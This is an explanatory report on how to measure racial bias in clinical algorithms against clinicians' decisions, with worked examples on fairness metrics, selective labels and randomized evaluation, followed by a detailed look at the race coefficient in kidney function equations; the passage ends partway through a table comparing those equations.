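# Measuring the bias of medical AI against human clinicians: lessons from race-adjusted clinical algorithms

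## Clinical algorithms, race, and what counts as bias

A clinical algorithm is a fixed rule, formula or model that turns patient data into an estimate, score or recommendation for use in care. Physicians use them to diagnose disease and predict its course, and health systems use them to decide who gets a place in a care program or a donated kidney. The simplest are short enough to fit on an index card. Most people now use "medical AI" to mean the newest kind, neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from large collections of examples.

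An algorithm applies one rule to everybody, which may make care more even than when each clinician judged alone, but may also repeat the same error on every patient in a group for as long as the rule is in use. Much of the debate grew out of older US tools that changed their results according to a patient's race. Those tools are simple enough to read line by line, so they are useful for learning how such errors arise and how to measure them.

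### How an algorithm enters a decision

Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, define an algorithm as any automated rule or tool that supports clinical decisions, from an age threshold for breast screening to Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal scans. Guidance from a panel convened by two US federal health agencies, *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias* (Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues, 2023), is about as broad. It covers rules as short as giving aspirin for a heart attack, because that rule was also derived from data on particular patients. A 2024 US federal rule, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR), covers "any automated or non-automated tool" used to support clinical decisions. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the health department's examples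 included the pulse oximeter, which clips to a finger to estimate blood oxygen, and the equations that estimated kidney function partly from race.

These tools all turn data into a score, and a threshold turns the score into an action, which a clinician may or may not be free to change. A pediatrician described one such tool to Chakradeo and colleagues, a score for children with inflammatory bowel disease. It uses the symptoms that the family reports and, in some cases, laboratory results to place the child in a mild, moderate or severe band. A mild score means waiting, with a follow-up in three to six months. A severe score means an in-person examination, blood tests and possibly an endoscopy, and the highest scores call for immediate steroids. For a moderate score, the clinician looks at what raised it and usually orders a further stool test. The clinician has room for judgment here, which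 is needed because bowel movements at night raise the score but the form doesn't record how late the child ate dinner.

A printed formula, a bedside device and a neural network all fit this description. The kidney equation uses a blood test, age and sex to produce an estimate, and a physician refers the patient to a specialist if the estimate falls below certain values. The oximeter converts light that has passed through a finger into a percentage, and a nurse starts oxygen if the percentage falls below a certain level. The retinal network grades an image, and the patient goes to an eye clinic if the grade is above a certain level. Clinicians can check the formula by hand but not the network, which matters a good deal when something goes wrong. Physicians can also overrule a risk score at the bedside, but they have much less leeway once a national allocation system has built a formula into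 its rules.

Errors can enter at any point in the sequence. The measurement may be off, the formula may contain a bad term, or a single threshold may suit one group better than another. For example, a single starting age for breast screening can serve Black and white patients unequally even though it doesn't mention race. Chakradeo and colleagues describe US research suggesting that screening would have to begin ten years earlier for Black patients than for white patients to reach similar detection rates.

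### Race in the medical record

The race field in a medical record holds a social category. Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, describe race as a sociopolitical construct based on physical features such as skin color, and as an imprecise proxy for both ancestry and lifetime exposures. US clinicians and researchers typically use the federal government's list of five races and two ethnicities. The patient, or a child's parent, usually picks from the list, but sometimes a registration clerk chooses based on the patient's appearance.

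The race recorded in medical records is often wrong. Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, compared children's records with parents' reports in a study of 4,333 participants. The recorded race matched exactly in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the health system. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a comparison in which electronic records correctly identified 70.9% of the patients who called themselves Black. Research papers are also inconsistent. Schaeffer, Gonzalez Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiological Assessment and Inference in Race-Based Clinical Algorithms*, cite a review of leading medical journals that found 81 different classifications of race and ethnicity. Fewer than 5% of the articles defined either term.

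This is a weak basis for an equation and for any audit of one, since an auditor comparing groups has to rely on the same field. Dropping the field would not help the auditor. Danish law prohibits or tightly restricts collecting data on race and ethnicity, and Chakradeo and colleagues point out that such limits determine which fairness checks anyone can run.

### Why developers put race into equations

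Developers usually included race for statistical reasons. They collected data on patients' characteristics and outcomes, fitted a regression (a method that estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with the outcome) and kept the characteristics that improved the prediction. Health outcomes in the United States differ by race for many reasons, so race was often kept. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons, which publishes risk calculators for heart surgery, included race on these grounds while conceding that "we do not know the underlying mechanism". Other developers did propose a mechanism. The developers of the kidney equations, for example, cited higher average muscle mass in Black patients, a claim that later analyses put in doubt.

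The standard catalogue of such tools is Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. It lists 13 race-adjusted tools from eight areas of medicine. Three of the entries give the flavor:

- A heart failure score from the American Heart Association added three points, meaning a higher risk of death, for any patient who was not Black.
- The STONE score, which estimates the chance of a kidney stone in patients with flank pain, gave three of its 13 points for not being Black, as many as for blood in the urine.
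- A calculator for vaginal birth after a cesarean section predicted a lower chance of success for African American and Hispanic women.

The developers of the STONE score gave no reason why Black patients should have fewer stones, and a later attempt to validate the score found that race did not predict them. The study behind the birth calculator had found that marital status and type of insurance also correlated with success, but the developers left both out and kept race. It was also unclear how to apply racial and ethnic adjustments to individual patients. Vyas and colleagues ask whether a pregnant patient from the Dominican Republic who identifies as both Black and Hispanic should get both deductions, a question no guideline answered.

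Much of the catalogue is now historical. The birth calculator's developers removed race in 2021, kidney specialists moved away from it at about the same time, and in 2023 the main American and European respiratory societies endorsed lung function equations without it. Cleveland Manchanda, Aikens and colleagues (2024) note in *Efforts in Organized Medicine to Eliminate Harmful Race-Based Clinical Algorithms* that medical specialty societies had developed or endorsed most of these tools, which is why the tools were widely adopted.

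The catalogue gives stronger evidence about what the tools computed than about what happened to patients. Most of its statements about harm are conditional, saying that a score "may" deter testing or "could" direct care elsewhere. The direction of an adjustment also doesn't show whether it hurts anyone, because that depends on what a high score leads to and whether the score is right. The heart failure score rated Black patients as lower risk, which could mean they received less attention. The surgeons' calculator raised their estimated risk of death in a low-risk bypass operation from 0.492% to 0.586%, which could keep them from getting the operation. A race term can also work in a group's favor, as in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, where the adjusted model placed more Black participants in the high-risk group.

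### Disparity and bias

A disparity is a difference between groups in care or outcomes, whatever its cause. Schaeffer and colleagues cite one from US kidney transplantation between 2010 and 2014. After two years on the waiting list, 11.4% of white candidates had received a kidney from a living donor, against 2.9% of Black candidates. The gap is large, but the two percentages alone do not explain it. Patients may differ in how many relatives are able to donate, for example, and transplant centers may turn away more of the relatives who volunteer. (Schaeffer and colleagues found that prospective Black donors do meet more barriers, including medical exclusions.)

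This report uses "bias" more narrowly, to mean an error in an estimate or decision that is systematically larger, or runs in a different direction, for one group than for another. The Framingham Offspring Risk Score, which predicts type 2 diabetes, shows this kind of bias when its predictions are compared with outcomes. Its developers built it on data that overrepresented white participants. Chakradeo and colleagues report that it overestimated the risk for non-Hispanic white people and underestimated it for non-Hispanic Black people.

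Bias and disparity can each occur without the other. A perfectly accurate diabetes score would give higher numbers in a group with more diabetes, which reflects a disparity but no bias. A biased score doesn't change care if nobody acts on it. A biased score can even reduce a disparity if it overstates need in a group that gets too little care. When people argue about whether an algorithm is "fair", often some mean bias and others mean disparity.

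### Misses, false alarms and calibration

Finding bias requires measuring errors separately for each group, and there are several ways to measure them. The miss rate is the share of patients needing a treatment or diagnosis who do not get it. The false alarm rate is the share of patients not needing it whom the tool flags anyway. False alarms waste resources, and with enough of them clinicians start to ignore the real warnings. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match outcomes. If a tool gives 100 people a 20% risk of diabetes, about 20 of them should develop it. Chin and colleagues similarly define an unbiased algorithm as one where patients with the same score have the same basic needs.

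These measures can conflict. Suppose two tools each screen the same two groups of 100 patients, with 40 ill patients in group A and 20 in group B. The first tool has equal error rates in the two groups. The second is calibrated in both. It gives every patient a risk of either 60% or 10% and flags those at 60%.

| | Equal-error tool, group A | Equal-error tool, group B | Calibrated tool, group A | Calibrated tool, group B |
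|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Patients flagged | 45 | 30 | 60 | 20 |
| Ill patients among the flagged | 36 | 18 | 36 | 12 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 15% | 15% | 40% | 10% |
| Share of the flagged who are ill | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The equal-error tool misses one ill patient in ten in each group. But a flag is correct 80% of the time in group A and 60% in group B, because group A has more ill people and fewer healthy people to flag by mistake. If the tool printed the average, 72%, beside every flag, that figure would be too low for group A and too high for group B, the same kind of error as in the Framingham Offspring score.

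The calibrated tool's risk estimates are correct for both groups. But most of group B is in the 10% band, including 8 of its 20 ill patients. An ill patient in group B is four times as likely to go unflagged as one in group A.

Better engineering can reduce this conflict but cannot remove it. When a disease is more common in one group than in another, a tool that makes any mistakes cannot equalize both error rates and also make a flag, or its absence, indicate the same chance of disease in each group. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* credits this general result to proofs by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova. The proofs concern exact equality, and the remaining gap may be tolerable. In an example in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (2026), a tool with equal error rates across groups with unequal prevalence still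 fell within the margin that the analysis treated as equivalent.

So somebody has to choose which measure matters most, and the choice depends on the use. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* states that no single criterion is generally accepted. For patients under surveillance after cancer treatment, its analysis used a low threshold of 5% risk because catching recurrences is critical. For a tool that patients and physicians use to discuss an elective operation, calibration seems the more natural requirement, because the patient will act on the number.

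All of these figures compare groups under the same tool and leave out what would have happened without it. Suppose that clinicians working alone miss 20% of the ill patients in group A and 60% in group B. The calibrated tool, which misses 10% and 40%, is then biased but still better than the clinicians for both groups, and it narrows the gap between the groups from 40 points to 30. If the clinicians instead miss 15% and 25%, the same tool triples the gap from 10 points to 30, and every hospital that installs it will reproduce that gap until someone changes the formula. The two cases differ only in the human baseline, meaning the decisions that clinicians make, or would have made, on the same patients without the algorithm. When does an algorithm narrow a gap that clinicians leave, and when does it entrench one?

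## Choosing what to compare the algorithm with

The answer depends partly on what an evaluator sets beside the algorithm. There are five main candidates, and they answer different questions.

- The clinician working without the tool. This is the human baseline. No other comparison shows whether care becomes more or less equal when an algorithm takes over from unaided judgment. It is also the hardest to measure.
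- The tool already in use. A hospital that buys a new risk score is often replacing an old one. Setting a race-free kidney equation beside the race-aware one shows which patients would cross a treatment threshold, but not which equation is closer to the truth. If the old tool was badly biased, beating it is easy.
- The clinician working with the new tool. Most medical algorithms only advise, and clinicians ignore some of the advice, perhaps more often for some patients than for others. An accurate algorithm may therefore change nothing, or change care for one group only.
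- A reference measurement of the truth, such as the oxygen level in arterial blood when the tool is a pulse oximeter. This gives the size of the error in each group. It leaves open whether a nurse without the device would have done better.
- The model's own answer after someone removes or changes the patient's group. Testers of language models often use this comparison because it needs no outcome data. If the answer changes, the label had an effect. If it doesn't, other details in the record may still be standing in for the label, and in neither case does the tester learn whether the answer was right.

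### One result, two true statements

Among patients who need a referral to a specialist, the clinicians' gap is the difference between the shares of white and Black patients whom clinicians refer. The algorithm's gap is the same difference when the algorithm decides. The change is the algorithm's gap minus the clinicians' gap, so a negative number means that the gap has narrowed.

| | Clinicians | Algorithm |
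|---|---|---|
| White patients referred | 70 | 85 |
| Black patients referred | 50 | 72 |
| Gap in referrals | 20 points | 13 points |
| White patients missed | 30 | 15 |
| Black patients missed | 50 | 28 |
| Ratio of missed patients, Black to white | 1.67 | 1.87 |

The change is 13 minus 20, or −7 points. A hospital could correctly say that the algorithm cut the racial gap by about a third. A critic could also correctly say that the algorithm misses Black patients 1.87 times as often as white patients, up from 1.67 times for clinicians.

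The algorithm refers 22 more Black patients and 15 more white patients than the clinicians did, so the gap narrows by 7. But the ratio of Black to white misses rises, because the algorithm cuts misses by 44% among Black patients (22 of 50) and by half among white patients (15 of 30). This ratio rises whenever misses fall by a smaller fraction in the group that already had more of them. With white referrals at 85, the algorithm would have to refer 75 Black patients to keep the ratio at 1.67, but only 65 to keep the gap at 20 points. Any number between 65 and 75 narrows the gap and worsens the ratio. The choice of ratio also matters, because the Black referral rate rises from 71% to 85% of the white rate, which looks like progress.

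The difference in points seems more useful for deciding whether to install the algorithm, since it counts patients. The ratio better shows who bears the remaining failures. Neither shows the level of care. For example, an algorithm that referred 52 white and 50 Black patients would have a gap of 2 points and a ratio of 1.04. Both measures would improve, even though the algorithm would refer no more Black patients and 18 fewer white patients. Both measures also ignore false alarms, so an algorithm that refers every patient has no gap.

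If the clinicians and the algorithm each handled separate sets of 100 patients per group, the 7-point change would have a standard error of about 9 points, so the whole improvement could also be due to chance. For a change of that size to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, each set would need around 620 patients per group, all of them in need of referral.

### What the records leave out

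The example assumes we know which 200 patients needed a referral. Hospital records seldom show this, because clinicians' decisions determine what gets recorded. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this difficulty in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) describes the medical version, in which only the patients a doctor chooses to test get a result. The data are consistent with any number of the untested patients having the disease, from none to all of them.

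Because of the missing outcomes, an evaluator can check only some of the disagreements between an algorithm and a clinician. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. When the model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment record showed who was right. When the model would have approved a loan that the officer had refused, there was no repayment record. Similarly, an evaluator can check an algorithm that would have cancelled a doctor's test, but not one that would have ordered a test the doctor skipped. If doctors test one group too little, most of the benefit an algorithm could bring that group would come from ordering the skipped tests, which the evaluator can't check.

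One way to estimate how many untested patients have the disease is to assume that they have it as often as tested patients with the same recorded age, symptoms and history. This fails when clinicians know things that the record omits, and Balachandar and colleagues give the examples of how much pain a patient is in and how sick the patient looks. Suppose two patients have identical records, and the doctor tests only the one who is grey and sweating. Applying that patient's risk to the other overstates the disease that the doctor missed. The doctor then looks worse than they were, and the algorithm gets credit for finding illness in people who were well. If doctors read such signs better in one group than in another, the overstatement also differs between the groups, and an evaluator could mistake that difference for a gap in care.

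Developers often have no independent outcome, so they treat a clinician's diagnosis as the truth. The clinician's error rate is then zero by definition, and every disagreement counts as the algorithm's error, even when the algorithm is right. If clinicians refer too few Black patients, an algorithm that copies them exactly will look fair. According to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, observational data alone are not enough to determine whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. Its suggested remedies include dedicated experiments, checks against other health outcomes and close review of a subset of the records.

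*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes another approach, which is to fill in missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision. The method assumes that this consistency comes from expertise. That assumption is reasonable for many routine cases but poor for measuring bias, because clinicians who share a prejudice or trained on the same faulty rule will also agree with each other.

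An average referral rate can also hide differences between clinicians. If clinicians refer 50 of 100 Black patients who need a referral, every clinician may be referring half, or half the clinicians may be referring 80% and the rest 20%. An algorithm that refers 72% does better than every clinician in the first case, but in the second it refers fewer of the patients who would have seen the better clinicians. Such differences exist among judges. In a study of pretrial detention in New York City, which Courthouse News covered in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Variation between clinicians can also produce a racial gap even when no clinician treats the groups differently, if Black patients more often see clinicians who refer few people.

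### Borrowing outcomes from lenient decision-makers

Researchers can also get around selective labels by using variation between decision-makers. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) does this to compare an algorithm with judges who decide whether to jail or release defendants before trial. Some judges release many more defendants than others. If cases reach judges more or less at random, lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have jailed, and the outcomes of those defendants are on record.

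The same reasoning applies in an emergency department, where the lenient decision-maker is the doctor who orders many tests. The numbers here are invented.

1. Doctor A tests 40 of every 100 patients and finds 16 with the disease. Doctor B tests 20 of every 100 and finds 9. Patients go to whichever doctor is free, so the two see the same mix of illness.
2. The evaluator takes doctor A's 40 tested patients, all of whom have a known result, and has the algorithm rank them by predicted risk.
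3. The evaluator keeps the 20 patients with the highest predicted risk and discards the other 20, which brings the number of tests down to doctor B's level.
4. If 12 of the remaining 20 have the disease, then doctor A's selection followed by the algorithm's ranking finds 12 ill patients with 20 tests. Doctor B found 9 with the same number.

The calculation uses no guesses about untested patients. Matching the number of tests matters because an algorithm that ordered more tests would find more disease even if it were no better at choosing whom to test. To study bias, the evaluator repeats the steps within each patient group and compares the results.

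The method requires random assignment and some doctors who test generously in every group. It also evaluates the algorithm only after doctor A has looked at all 100 patients and set aside 60. An algorithm working alone would rank everybody, including people who doctor A could see were well. To extend the result to that case, an evaluator must assume that doctor A learned little from seeing the patients that wasn't already in their records.

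This approach is harder to defend in medicine than in court because patients are less likely to be assigned at random. Patients choose their doctors, family physicians send complicated cases to particular specialists, and triage nurses may send the sickest people to senior staff. If doctor A's patients were sicker to begin with, the algorithm would get credit for finding illness that doctor B never had the chance to find. Assignment is closer to random in emergency shifts than in most of medicine. Doctors also differ both in how often they order a test and in how well they read it, so a "known result" may not mean the same thing for two doctors. The most serious problem for measuring bias arises if even the doctors who test most readily seldom test Black patients, because there are then few outcomes to use for the patients in question.

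Information from outside the clinic can fill part of that gap. Balachandar and colleagues studied 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. About 51% had a mammogram in the following ten years, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. National statistics suggested a rate of about 2% for everyone. Together these figures imply a rate of roughly 1% among the untested women, where the data alone would have allowed anything from 0% to 100%. The model also assumes that some characteristics don't affect testing once risk is accounted for. A woman's height, for example, shouldn't change her chance of a mammogram except through her risk of cancer. Balachandar and colleagues did not make this assumption for race or income, because access to care differs, so the model can estimate how far testing departs from risk by race and income. These estimates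 depend on the national rate, which may be too low for an under-tested group if the statistics count only diagnosed cancers.

A second possibility is an outcome that is recorded whatever the decision. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) ran a randomized trial with child protection workers, who decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. An agency's own files contain the most information about the families it investigates, so Grimon and Mills linked the reports to statewide hospital records, which cover injuries to children whether or not anyone visited the home. Death registers and emergency admissions are similar sources in medicine. An untested patient who collapses a month later can still appear in these records, although less reliably in groups that have trouble getting to a hospital.

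### Randomizing who sees the recommendation

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for comparing the decisions of a human alone, an algorithm alone, and a human with the algorithm's advice. A human makes every decision in the study, so it is feasible even where law or ethics rules out leaving the choice to a machine. For each case, researchers randomize whether the human sees the algorithm's recommendation, and they record the recommendation either way.

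Their own trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to require cash bail in 1,891 first-arrest cases. The medical equivalent is a doctor deciding whether to treat. The framework counts a decision as correct if it fits what would have happened without treatment. A patient who would have become ill should get treatment, and a patient who would have stayed well should not. Here are invented results per 1,000 patients:

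| | Doctor alone | Doctor with algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 300 | 340 |
| Untreated, became ill | 70 | 45 |
| Untreated, stayed well | 630 | 615 |

Misses, the untreated patients who became ill, can be counted directly and fall by 25. False alarms can't be counted, because nobody can see how a treated patient would have done without treatment. The framework still lets us calculate the change in their number. Because patients were assigned at random, the number who would have stayed well untreated is the same in both columns, apart from random variation. These patients are either false alarms or patients whom the doctor rightly left untreated. The second group falls from 630 to 615, so false alarms must have risen by 15. The total number of false alarms in each column remains unknown.

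Total errors therefore fall by 10 per 1,000. If a false alarm costs ℓ times as much as a miss, the change in total cost is

−25 + 15ℓ

which is negative, and so favors the algorithm, as long as ℓ is below about 1.67. For a cheap pill with few side effects, ℓ may be close to zero. For major surgery it could be well above the limit. D'Amour points out that the calculation needs only two quantities that evaluators commonly record already: how often the decision-maker holds back from intervening, and how often those cases turn out badly. For a diagnostic test, the visible and hidden parts swap places. Disease shows up only in tested patients, but the total number of ill patients is again equal in both columns, so each extra case found is one fewer missed.

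In the referral example, such a trial could support only one of the two true statements. Suppose that the algorithm's column came from clinicians working with its advice, and that patients who wrongly went without a referral turned up later with advanced disease. The trial would show that misses fell by half among white patients and by 44% among Black patients, which is enough to establish that the ratio of miss rates worsened by a factor of 1.12 (1.87 divided by 1.67). Calculating the gaps of 20 and 13 points also requires the total number of patients in each group who needed a referral. That total can't be obtained from the trial, because nobody learns which of the referred patients would have been fine without a referral. An evaluator might publish the ratio simply because it is the figure the data can support. With an outside estimate of how common the disease is in each group, the evaluator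 could report both the ratio and the gaps.

The algorithm alone is harder to assess because it never decides anything in the trial. However, the trial records its recommendation for every patient, and the outcome for every patient the doctor left untreated. The uncertainty comes from patients whom the doctor treated and the algorithm would have left untreated. Each is either a false alarm by the doctor that the algorithm would have avoided, or a correct treatment that the algorithm would have missed. Counting them all as false alarms gives one limit on the difference in errors, and counting them all as correct treatments gives the other. In Dane County, the judge working without the tool required cash bail against its recommendation in 9.4% of cases. Either the judge or the tool was wrong in each of those cases, so the difference between their error counts can vary by two per case, and that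 half of the trial alone leaves a range 18.8 percentage points wide. Combining both halves narrows the range. The limits were still tight enough for Ben-Michael and colleagues to conclude that the tool alone would have required bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. They then applied the same calculation to a language model, Llama 3, using the old cases without a new trial.

Such limits are wider for small groups. Non-white women made up 8% of the Dane County cases, or about 150 people across both halves of the trial.

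### Where the framework fails in medicine

The framework assumes that chance determines whether a doctor sees the algorithm's recommendation, or that the evaluator has recorded everything that influenced whether the doctor saw it. It also assumes that in every case the doctor could have been either shown the recommendation or not. A hospital can guarantee both by randomly choosing the cases in which the doctor sees it. The framework further assumes that the recommendation affects the patient only through the doctor's decision, which is harder to guarantee. If a doctor tells a patient that the algorithm rated them as high risk, the patient may quit smoking or come back sooner, which changes the outcome even though the treatment is the same.

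The framework's definition of a correct decision also causes a problem. It counts withholding the drug from a patient with an untreatable cancer as a miss, even though the patient will do badly with or without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right choice may depend on what would happen under each decision, and that accounting for both requires stronger assumptions.

The framework also assumes that the advice a doctor sees for one patient has no effect on how the doctor handles the next. But doctors who use a tool every day may come to rely on it, ignore its alerts or learn to decide as it does, and these changes carry over to the patients for whom the trial hides the recommendation. The "doctor alone" decisions in such a trial may therefore differ from those of a doctor who never had the tool. If reliance has weakened the doctor's skills, the unaided decisions get worse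 and the tool looks better than it is. If the doctor has learned from the tool, the unaided decisions improve and the tool may look useless.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behavior with repeated use. They define the immediate effect as what the tool does for a clinician who sees it for the first time, and the habituation effect as the further change that comes with use. The sum of the two is the global effect, which compares clinicians who always have the tool with clinicians who never do. The skilling effect compares clinicians who lose the tool after long use with clinicians who never had it, so it directly measures how far the human baseline has moved.

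Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomizing clinicians instead of patients. Some clinicians have the tool throughout, some never have it, and the rest start or stop using it at staggered times. The design removes the bias but gives noisier estimates than the usual alternatives. The noise is a problem when the aim is to measure a difference between patient groups, which takes more data than measuring an overall effect. The study also has to begin before the tool is in general use, because afterwards every clinician may already have worked with it.

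## The race term in kidney function equations

Evaluators have a reference measurement for kidney function, although few patients ever get one. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter out of the blood each minute. A laboratory can measure it by injecting a substance that the kidneys filter out, such as iohexol, and timing how fast it clears. This is too cumbersome for routine care, so clinicians use the kidney equations to calculate an estimate, the eGFR, mainly from a blood test.

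Both figures are in milliliters per minute per 1.73 square meters of body surface, and a "point" below means one such unit. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) lists the thresholds in international guidelines. A GFR below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease, a GFR below 30 calls for a kidney specialist, and at 20 or below a patient can join the waiting list for a transplant. An error of three points is harmless for a patient at 90 but may change the care of a patient at 21.

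### What else changes creatinine

The usual blood test measures creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Muscles turn a small, steady fraction of their stored creatine into creatinine every day, and the kidneys remove most of it. When filtration slows, creatinine builds up until removal matches production again. Roughly, then,

creatinine in the blood = production ÷ GFR

so a high reading can mean weak kidneys or high production. Somebody who makes 16% more creatinine than average will have a reading about 16% higher with perfectly normal kidneys.

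Ávila, Mora Sánchez and colleagues (2025) review other factors that affect creatinine readings in *The Metabolism of Creatinine and Its Usefulness to Evaluate Kidney Function*. Men excrete about a third more creatinine a day than women, mostly because they have more muscle. Cooked meat contains creatinine, and in an experiment the review cites, eating it lowered eGFR by about 24 points within two hours. The kidneys also move some creatinine into the urine without filtering it. The antibiotic trimethoprim blocks this process, which raises creatinine by 15% to 30% without changing filtration. Gut bacteria also break down some creatinine, and they break down more when the kidneys are failing.

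A formula can correct for age and sex, which are in every medical record, but not for meat the patient ate the night before or for muscle mass that nobody has measured.

### How race entered the equations

The race coefficient dates from *A more accurate method to estimate glomerular filtration rate from serum creatinine* (1999). The data came from 1,628 patients with chronic kidney disease in the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study, which tested whether a low-protein diet and blood pressure treatment slow the disease. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *How Bias Persists*, 12% of these patients were Black. Their creatinine was consistently higher than the other patients', and the resulting MDRD equation raised a Black patient's estimate by about 21%. The researchers had not measured muscle mass, but they wrote that on average "black persons have greater muscle mass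 than white persons", citing three small studies.

Ten years later the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) pooled ten studies with 8,254 participants, 2,601 of them Black. The group regressed the logarithm of measured GFR on age, sex, race and the logarithm of creatinine. Because the regression predicts a logarithm, the race term becomes a multiplier when the result is converted back to GFR. At the same creatinine, age and sex, Black participants' measured GFR was on average 1.159 times that of the others, and this number became the race coefficient. The group also tried adding diabetes, earlier transplants and body weight, but left them out because none improved the estimates much.

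The 95% confidence interval around the coefficient is narrow, from 1.144 to 1.170, but it accounts only for sampling error. Black participants differed from the others in ways besides race. Among Black participants, 11% had diabetes and 3% were hoping to donate a kidney, compared with 37% and 17% of the others. The regression did not adjust for which study each person came from, so the coefficient could reflect differences between the studies.

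That probably isn't the main explanation, because a similar coefficient appears within a single study. In *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied 1,248 US patients with kidney disease, 458 of them Black, all from the same long-running project. At the same creatinine, age and sex, measured GFR was 12.8% higher in the Black patients.

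### One patient under the old and new equations

The 2009 CKD-EPI equation is

eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

In 2021 the group refitted the model to the same data without the race term, which also shifted the other numbers slightly:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

Scr is creatinine in milligrams per deciliter, and κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women. The min and max terms switch between two curves at κ. Below κ, the estimate falls slowly as creatinine rises. The exponent α for this curve is −0.411 for men and −0.329 for women in the old equation, and −0.302 and −0.241 in the new one. Above κ, the estimate falls much faster, and doubling creatinine cuts it by more than half.

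Take a man of 50 with a creatinine of 3.6. Dividing by 0.9 gives 4, so the min term equals 1 and drops out.

- 2009 equation, recorded as non-Black: 141 × 4^−1.209 × 0.993^50 = 141 × 0.187 × 0.704 = 18.6
- 2009 equation, recorded as Black: the same result × 1.159 = 21.5
- 2021 equation: 142 × 4^−1.200 × 0.9938^50 = 142 × 0.189 × 0.733 = 19.7

Patients can start accruing waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR is 20 or below. Under the old equation, this man could join the list if the registration desk had recorded him as non-Black, but not if it had recorded him as Black. In the second case, he would wait another six months to join if his eGFR were falling by three points a year. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the US transplant network has in effect required the new equation since 2022, and under that equation he qualifies however his race was recorded.

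Some non-Black patients who qualified under the old equation no longer qualify under the new one. Under the old equation, a man of 50 reached the threshold at a creatinine of 3.39 if recorded as non-Black and 3.83 if recorded as Black. Under the new one, he reaches it at 3.56 regardless of race, so a white man of 50 with a creatinine of 3.5 no longer qualifies.

### What became of the muscle explanation

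If muscle is the reason for the coefficient, measuring muscle should make the coefficient unnecessary. Hsu and colleagues tested this by passing a weak electrical current through each patient's body to estimate lean mass and collecting urine for 24 hours to measure creatinine excretion. Adjusting for lean mass reduced the race coefficient only slightly, from 12.8% to 12.4%, and adjusting for urinary creatinine reduced it to 10.7%. The combination of measurements that explained the most still left a coefficient of 8.7%. Diet didn't explain the difference, since the Black patients reported eating slightly less protein, and the two groups did not differ in how much creatinine bypassed the filters.

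Another test comes from patients on dialysis, whose kidneys have little effect on creatinine. Among 501 such patients, creatinine was 1.68 mg/dL higher in Black than in white patients, and an electrical estimate of muscle did not explain the difference. Creatinine was also 1.61 mg/dL higher in Asian than in white patients, two groups that the 2009 equation put in the same category.

Williams defends the muscle explanation, arguing that the electrical method measures muscle poorly and that adjusting for a poor measurement removes only part of a real effect. In a French study that Williams cites, adjusting for the muscle around the lower spine, measured on CT scans, accounted for nearly all of the difference in creatinine between Black and white patients. The French samples were modest, but the objection is statistically sound, and better measurements may well leave less unexplained than the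 8.7% that Hsu and colleagues found. Differences in how the gut disposes of creatinine, which Hsu and colleagues did not measure, are another possible explanation.

So muscle seems to explain some of the coefficient and might explain most of it. But even if it explains most of it, that is an odd reason to keep race in the equation, because muscle varies widely among Black patients and among white patients. An equation that multiplies by 1.159 gives a frail 80-year-old Black woman the same percentage increase as a Black bodybuilder.

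### Moving the error between groups

The CKD-EPI group tested its equations against measured GFR in 4,050 people from 12 other studies, 579 of whom were Black. The table gives the median error in points, where a plus sign means the estimate was too high. It also gives the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value, a common standard for clinical use.

| Equation | Median error, Black | Median error, non-Black | Within 30%, Black | Within 30%, non-Black |
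|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine with race (2009) | +3.7 | +0.5 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Same, coefficient dropped | −7.1 | +0.5 | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| Creatinine, refitted without race (2021) | −3.6 | +3.9 | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Cystatin C (2012) | +0.1 | −0.7 | 84.6% | 88.9% |
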